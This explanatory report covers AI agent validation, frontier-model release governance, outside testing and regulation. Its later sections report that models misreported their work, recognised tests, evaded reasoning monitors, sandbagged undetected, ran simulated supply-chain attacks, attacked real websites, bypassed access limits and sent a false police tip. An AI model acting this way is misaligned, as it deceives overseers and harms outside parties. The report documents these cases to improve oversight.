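Dixon proposes a new method for validating agents. Testing only an agent's results can mislead, because an agent may do well despite poor judgement or badly despite accurate predictions. Dixon describes the agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting when the true state of the world is hidden. This divides the agent's work into five stages: observations, beliefs, forecasts, actions and utility (how much the result is worth to the organisation).

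For the payments agent, the hidden state might be whether an invoice is genuine or comes from a criminal who has taken over a supplier's email. Suppose 1% of invoices are fraudulent, and that 80% of fraudulent invoices but only 2% of genuine ones give a new bank account. When an invoice gives a new account, Bayes' rule puts the chance of fraud at

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 29%

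Dixon's full formula also allows the hidden state to change between observations. A validator could now check each later stage separately:

1. **Beliefs.** Among many invoices that the agent gives a 29% chance of fraud, about 29% should turn out to be fraudulent.
2. **Forecasts.** On a $4,000 invoice, the agent should forecast an average loss of about $1,160 if it pays.
3. **Actions.** If a phone call to the supplier costs $30 and would settle the matter, the agent should hold the payment.
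4. **Utility.** The bank should check that the agent's objective includes everything it cares about, such as paying honest suppliers on time.

An agent that calculates 29% and pays anyway has a different fault from one that calculates 1%. The bank might fix the first with a rule that blocks risky payments, but the second needs better information or a better model.

The method depends on choosing the right hidden states. If the payments agent can only classify invoices as genuine or fraudulent, an honest supplier's duplicate invoice fits neither category well. Dixon calls the risk of choosing the wrong states state-space risk, and warns that better forecasting later in the process cannot remove it.

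### Dixon's portfolio agent

Dixon demonstrated the method on an agent that managed a small portfolio. Each month, an OpenAI language model received a summary of market and economic data along with its previous beliefs, then assigned probabilities to five states of the economy. Conventional formulas turned these probabilities into return forecasts and divided the money among seven shares, a gold fund and a bond fund. The price data ran from June 2024 to June 2026. Dixon compared the agent with several simple strategies, including one that weighted every asset equally.

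| | Agent | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Volatility | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.68 | 1.26 |

The equal-weight portfolio earned more, but the agent took less risk, and Dixon concludes that the agent made better decisions. The evidence for this is weak because the results cover only 18 decisions over about 1.4 years. Each Sharpe ratio therefore has a standard error of about 0.84, twice the difference between the two ratios. The portfolios' returns are partly correlated, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests, but not precise enough to show which made better decisions.

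The agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Growth of 15.9% a year with volatility of 10.9% implies a Sharpe ratio of about 1.4, even before subtracting the risk-free rate. The same calculation for equal weights gives 1.27, close to the reported figure. With a ratio of 1.4, the agent would also no longer lead on Dixon's measure of utility, which subtracts a penalty for risk from the average return.

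Dixon reported the agent's ratio across the seven combinations of settings tested, not just for the best one. It ranged from 1.58 to 1.75. Removing the language model's beliefs lowered the ratio from 1.68 to 1.60, a difference too small to show that the beliefs helped.

The test of the beliefs is more informative. Nobody can observe the true state of the economy, so Dixon assigned each period a state based on the returns that followed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability the agent gave and what happened (1 if the state occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The last column shows the score for always giving the state's actual frequency as the probability.

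| State | Average probability given | Actual frequency | Agent's Brier score | Score for a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 7.4% | 27.8% | 0.255 | 0.201 |
| Soft landing | 7.5% | 22.2% | 0.202 | 0.173 |
| Inflation shock | 16.5% | 16.7% | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Recession | 13.6% | 0% | 0.022 | 0 |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 33.3% | 0.336 | 0.222 |

The agent greatly overestimated the chance of a crisis and underestimated the chances of both favourable states. A statistical test rejected its probabilities for the favourable states at the 5% level, but with so few periods, the test could easily have missed errors in the probabilities for the other states.

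For inflation shocks, guessing 16.7% every month would have earned a slightly better Brier score than the agent's. The score therefore does not support Dixon's view that the close match for these shocks is a sign that the agent can identify them with reasonable accuracy. The constant guesses have the benefit of hindsight, but always guessing 50% needs none, and its score of 0.25 would still have beaten the agent's for both crises and AI booms.

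The example is therefore better evidence for Dixon's method than for the agent. A bank that looked only at the reported Sharpe ratio might have approved the agent, but checking the agent's beliefs would have shown that it often misjudged the economy and may have been lucky.

The check was possible because the language model only supplied probabilities, and separate formulas chose the trades. Many agents reason and act in one stream of text, and any probability they state may have little influence on what they do. A bank could make its payments agent easier to validate by having the language model record the chance of fraud and having ordinary software decide whether to hold the payment.

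### What the bank should approve

The bank could validate the language model, the model with its scaffold, the agent's permissions, or the whole workflow, including the people in it.

The vendor's tests of the language model may reveal general weaknesses, such as a tendency to misread tables, but they don't show how often the agent pays the wrong supplier. Testing the model with its scaffold gives an error rate on invoices. The agent's permissions, such as a daily limit of $100,000, cap the loss from mistaken payments.

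Only a test of the whole workflow shows how many wrong payments leave the bank. Suppose the agent makes mistakes on 20 of its 1,000 invoices a day, and software that checks payments against the list of approved suppliers stops 12 of them. During a trial, a clerk reviews every payment and catches six of the other eight, so two wrong payments a day go out. After the trial, she reviews only payments above $5,000. She catches the two mistakes among them, but the other six now go out each day, three times as many as during the trial, even though the agent hasn't changed.

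The clerk can't keep reviewing every payment, because 1,000 payments at two minutes each take 33 hours. The OCC framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster notes that a human on the loop must be able to intervene in practice. A clerk watching a screen can't do that if payments leave instantly. Holding each small payment for an hour would give her time to stop a suspicious series.

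The bank should therefore approve the whole workflow for a stated use and name the version of each part. It should also test the parts separately, because a workflow test alone may not show whether a rise in wrong payments comes from the model, the supplier list or the clerk. Finally, it should record which workflows share a language model, since one bad update could affect them all.

### Which changes reopen approval

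Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC framework, a bank may reassess an agent when a material change occurs. For the payments agent, the approval might include these rules:

| Change | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the language model | A repeat of the main workflow tests and a new approval |
| An engineer rewords the prompt | An automated test against the approved version |
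| The agent gains a tool that edits suppliers' account details | A new approval, with tests by people who try to steal money |
| The payment limit rises from $5,000 to $50,000 | A new approval |
| The clerk starts to review a sample instead of every large payment | A new approval |
| The bank adds foreign suppliers | A test on their invoices, while clerks continue to pay them |

Raising the limit means a single mistake could cost ten times as much, and the agent would handle larger invoices that clerks used to approve. A bank that asked only whether accuracy had changed might not review the decision, because the agent would be just as accurate on the invoices it already pays. The OCC's three criteria for ranking risk make a good test here. A bank should reopen approval if a change raises the possible harm, transfers a decision from a person to the agent, or reduces human oversight. It should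 also reopen approval if the earlier tests no longer resemble the agent's work, as with the foreign invoices.

Changes to an agent's tools need particular care because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can edit account details but not make payments cannot send money to a criminal by itself, and neither can one that pays only accounts a clerk has checked. An agent with both powers could follow a criminal's instructions, replace a supplier's account details with the criminal's, and pay that account. The validator should therefore review the full set of permissions whenever one is added.

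The bank should be able to remove a permission or lower a limit immediately, without waiting for validation. Restoring an earlier version of the software is riskier, as Knight Capital found, so the bank should test that version in advance.

### AI as a validator's assistant

Without automation, this many repeated checks would overload a validation team. Ordinary software can rerun the 2,000 saved invoices and compare account numbers. An AI agent could also read the documentation, look for cases the tests leave out and create invoices designed to deceive the payments agent. Bank supervisors have begun to use AI themselves. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare its November framework, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the content.

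Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so an AI assistant may miss the same faults as the agent. Using a different vendor's model may reduce the overlap, but the bank should measure what the assistant adds.

It could plant 50 faulty payments among the 2,000. Suppose ordinary software finds 35 of them and the AI assistant finds 40, including 33 that the software also found. The assistant has added seven discoveries. If it also flags 200 correct payments, and a person needs five minutes to clear each one, those seven discoveries require about 17 hours of review. That may be worthwhile before the first release of an agent that can send money, but too much work to repeat after every change to a prompt.

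## Who approves a frontier AI agent for release, and on what evidence?

A bank's risk committee can refuse a model that the lending business wants to use. At companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable of their time), the people who approve a release also run the business that sells the model. They write the rules for the decision, invite outsiders to test the model, and publish much of the evidence on release day. The outside testers can report a problem but cannot stop the release.

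### The developers' own rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes what the company will do when a model acquires one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. Staff prepare separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. As OpenAI explained when it introduced this version, a Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company. Management makes the final decision, though a safety committee of the board can delay a release.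 OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model.

The same version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. Experts were divided on the update, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it. The clause makes some sense if withholding a model would no longer prevent any harm, but it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. A bank validator would not approve a faulty credit model because another bank already uses it.

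Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months in addition to the test results it releases with each model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

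Under version 2 of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided on deployment and then informed the board. Staff could report violations anonymously. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This gives people without a financial interest a way to object, although requesting a review is a much weaker power than a veto. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews.

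The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. One of Google's own governance bodies must judge the safety case adequate before general release. Google publishes a model card and has published separate reports on how its leading models performed in the framework's tests.

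### GPT-6.2 Astra, from outside access to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both examined it beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | SecureBio reports preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated launch candidates |
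| 10–13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model and publishes its system card |
| 1–2 December | AISI and SecureBio publish their results |

In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the same day as the model, so the public could not use it to object before the release.

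The card rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It is also the first model OpenAI has released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several less favourable findings from the card. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model more often omitted known obstacles from reports on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also became easier to talk into harmful answers, a problem OpenAI partly corrected.

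On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor. Mowshowitz argues that this means OpenAI is losing ground, because the newer model recognises tests more often. This is plausible, since models sometimes behave better when they know they are being tested, but the card doesn't show how much this affected the scores. Capability ratings have a similar weakness. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

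When a model is rated Critical, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the public version has tighter restrictions on hacking requests, while a smaller group of approved security users can get a more permissive version. Anthropic also sells one model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations it has vetted. Each approval therefore covers a model with particular safeguards and a particular group of users, much as a bank might approve a credit model only for existing customers.

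Outside testing also led to a fix in the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes versions with different levels of protection, including one with the separate filters for biological requests turned off. Without those filters, the model should still have refused to help users evade the checks that companies make before they manufacture DNA, but it refused only 2.1% of such requests. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

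Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request, so ordinary users could not have exploited the weakness directly. But someone might find a way past the filters, and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. SecureBio had four days to produce its preliminary findings and a week to examine the updated candidates.

Some of the evidence in the card is preliminary. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model could not have memorised these results, but the sample is so small that a score of 70% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. OpenAI fairly describes the test as exploratory.

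### Who the outside testers are

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute as a government organisation, founded in 2023, that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Under an earlier name, CAISI signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test models before and after release. The agreements gave CAISI access to the models but no right to block their release. Later that year, AISI and CAISI published joint reports on models from both companies.

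METR relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. Its control over publication has varied. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra but chose its own methods and published a full technical report after the release.

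All these testers depend on the developer for early access. A tester who publishes embarrassing results could be invited late or not at all the next time, and might worry about this even if nobody threatens it.

Outside tests can still give a very different picture from the developer's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into imitation open-source projects. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, notes that no real systems were affected. The tests covered different situations, so both results can be right, but a reader who saw only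 OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a view of the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on alignment tests by two outside evaluators, AISI and Apollo Research, so its readers had more information than the announcement provided.

Outside testers can also supply harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so that result can't show how far the model's ability extends. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard ones.

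### The UK institute's test of the Critical rating

AISI's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), directly addressed one of the ratings behind the release. It describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed as its hardest cybersecurity test. Zero Energy had no planted way in and stronger security than the network in AISI's April report, which was weakly defended and had a deliberately planted route. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that earlier test, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

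GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the 12 runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

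AISI disclosed that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but according to Thesis9 they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The network also had no security staff watching for intruders. The next version of the test will separate breaking into the network from moving around inside it.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. An attack that begins with a foothold doesn't quite meet that description, so the error weakens the evidence on this point. AISI still concluded that its results support the Critical rating, which is reasonable because the models found their own route through a network that security experts had reviewed, and underrating a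 Critical model would be more dangerous than overrating a less capable one.

AISI turned off the cybersecurity safeguards for the test, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the release was safe. AISI agreed with OpenAI's rating this time. If it had considered the rating too low, it could have told the company and later the public, but it couldn't have changed the rating.

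### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can choose to show compliance by following a 2025 code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The main exceptions are models that are at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, and developers that look properly for an evaluator but can't find one. Signatories also send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

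The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can fine developers or order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not approve models in advance.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require any to. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about whether the developer followed its framework.

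New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. But GovAI points out that developers' own frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules. The American laws therefore largely hold developers to promises they wrote themselves. This arrangement is still stricter in one respect than the April 2026 guidance for US banks, under which non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism. A Californian developer that breaks its published rules can face a penalty, though it may revise the rules if it publishes the change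 and its reasons.

### Proposals for licensed auditors

Some lawmakers in California have tried to go further. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits.

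The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious system, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set goals, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition might lead them to find better methods than a government agency would, but it might also make them lenient, so the government would have to check their work and be prepared to withdraw their licences.

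Evidence from pollution control suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

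AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. But an AI auditor has a harder task, because no instrument measures whether an agent is safe. Rechecking an audit would require a second team to repeat much of the work, and few people can do it.

### Skill, incentive and standing

Bank supervisors look for skill, incentive and standing in anyone who challenges a model. Outside testers have skill in their own areas. SecureBio had virology experts question GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on its networks. Their incentives are better than the developer's, although they depend on the developer for access. Their standing is much weaker than a bank validator's. The 2011 banking guidance suggested judging validators by the changes they bring about. SecureBio did well by that measure, but the change happened because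 OpenAI chose to act on the report.

Developers can answer that their own staff know the models best, and SecureBio's use of OpenAI's suggestions supports this. They can also point to the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 69 days after the card for Fable 5.1. An eight-week validation would take up most of either period. Some details also have to stay secret, since a full account of how a tester got past a safeguard would help attackers. Each outsider with access to a version without safeguards also has an account that someone could steal.

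Developers sometimes act against their immediate interests too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused a planned training run, its largest of that type. An unreleased model had reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, and the company wanted stronger safeguards and a new version of its framework before going ahead.

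Critics reply that a company can reverse such choices as easily as it makes them. For example, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause and OpenAI loosened its rules with a clause about rivals, both while competing to release more capable models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold for self-improvement, but doubts that its extra precautions would be enough when they are most needed.

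The critics have the better case on incentives and standing, and the developers on skill and speed. In a partial compromise, developers could run most of the tests, as they sometimes do at banks, while an outsider with guaranteed access reviews the results and repeats the most important tests. Bank examiners routinely see confidential information, so secrecy is a reason to restrict what the outsider publishes, but not to deny them a say in the decision.

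The main drawback of giving outsiders a veto is delay. A mistaken refusal would keep a useful model from the public, and a reviewer who is blamed for accidents but not for delays may refuse too often. A more limited power would reduce this risk. For example, an evaluator could postpone a release for 30 days by giving written reasons, after which the board would have to publish its reply.

### Tests that reached the real world

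The frameworks and laws focus on release, but an agent can affect people outside the company before then. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported on cybersecurity tests whose environments were mistakenly connected to the open internet. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The models also ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

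Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. This supports the developers' concern that outsiders add security risks, although Anthropic was also responsible for checking the environments its models ran in.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed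 the White House, and judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

The harm was small partly by luck. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but a more convincing one might have sent detectives after an innocent person. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

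The tests affected the owners of these websites as a deployment would have. An agent with live web access can submit a form or attack a server during an evaluation just as it can after release, and a release committee that meets after the test is too late to protect the people affected. Developers therefore need to approve a test before it starts. Someone outside the team running it should confirm what the agent can reach, what limits the software enforces and who will stop the agent.

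In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed by then. Anthropic released the model, so it evidently considered a low risk acceptable, and it did not need any outside body to agree.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automated check on evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

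This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. OpenAI's largest errors in forecasting misbehaviour arose mostly because its simulated software differed from the real system, and an agent that has only seen copies of websites may behave differently on live ones. Developers could recover some realism by testing on real websites with the owners' agreement, using harmless test accounts and keeping a person ready to stop the run.
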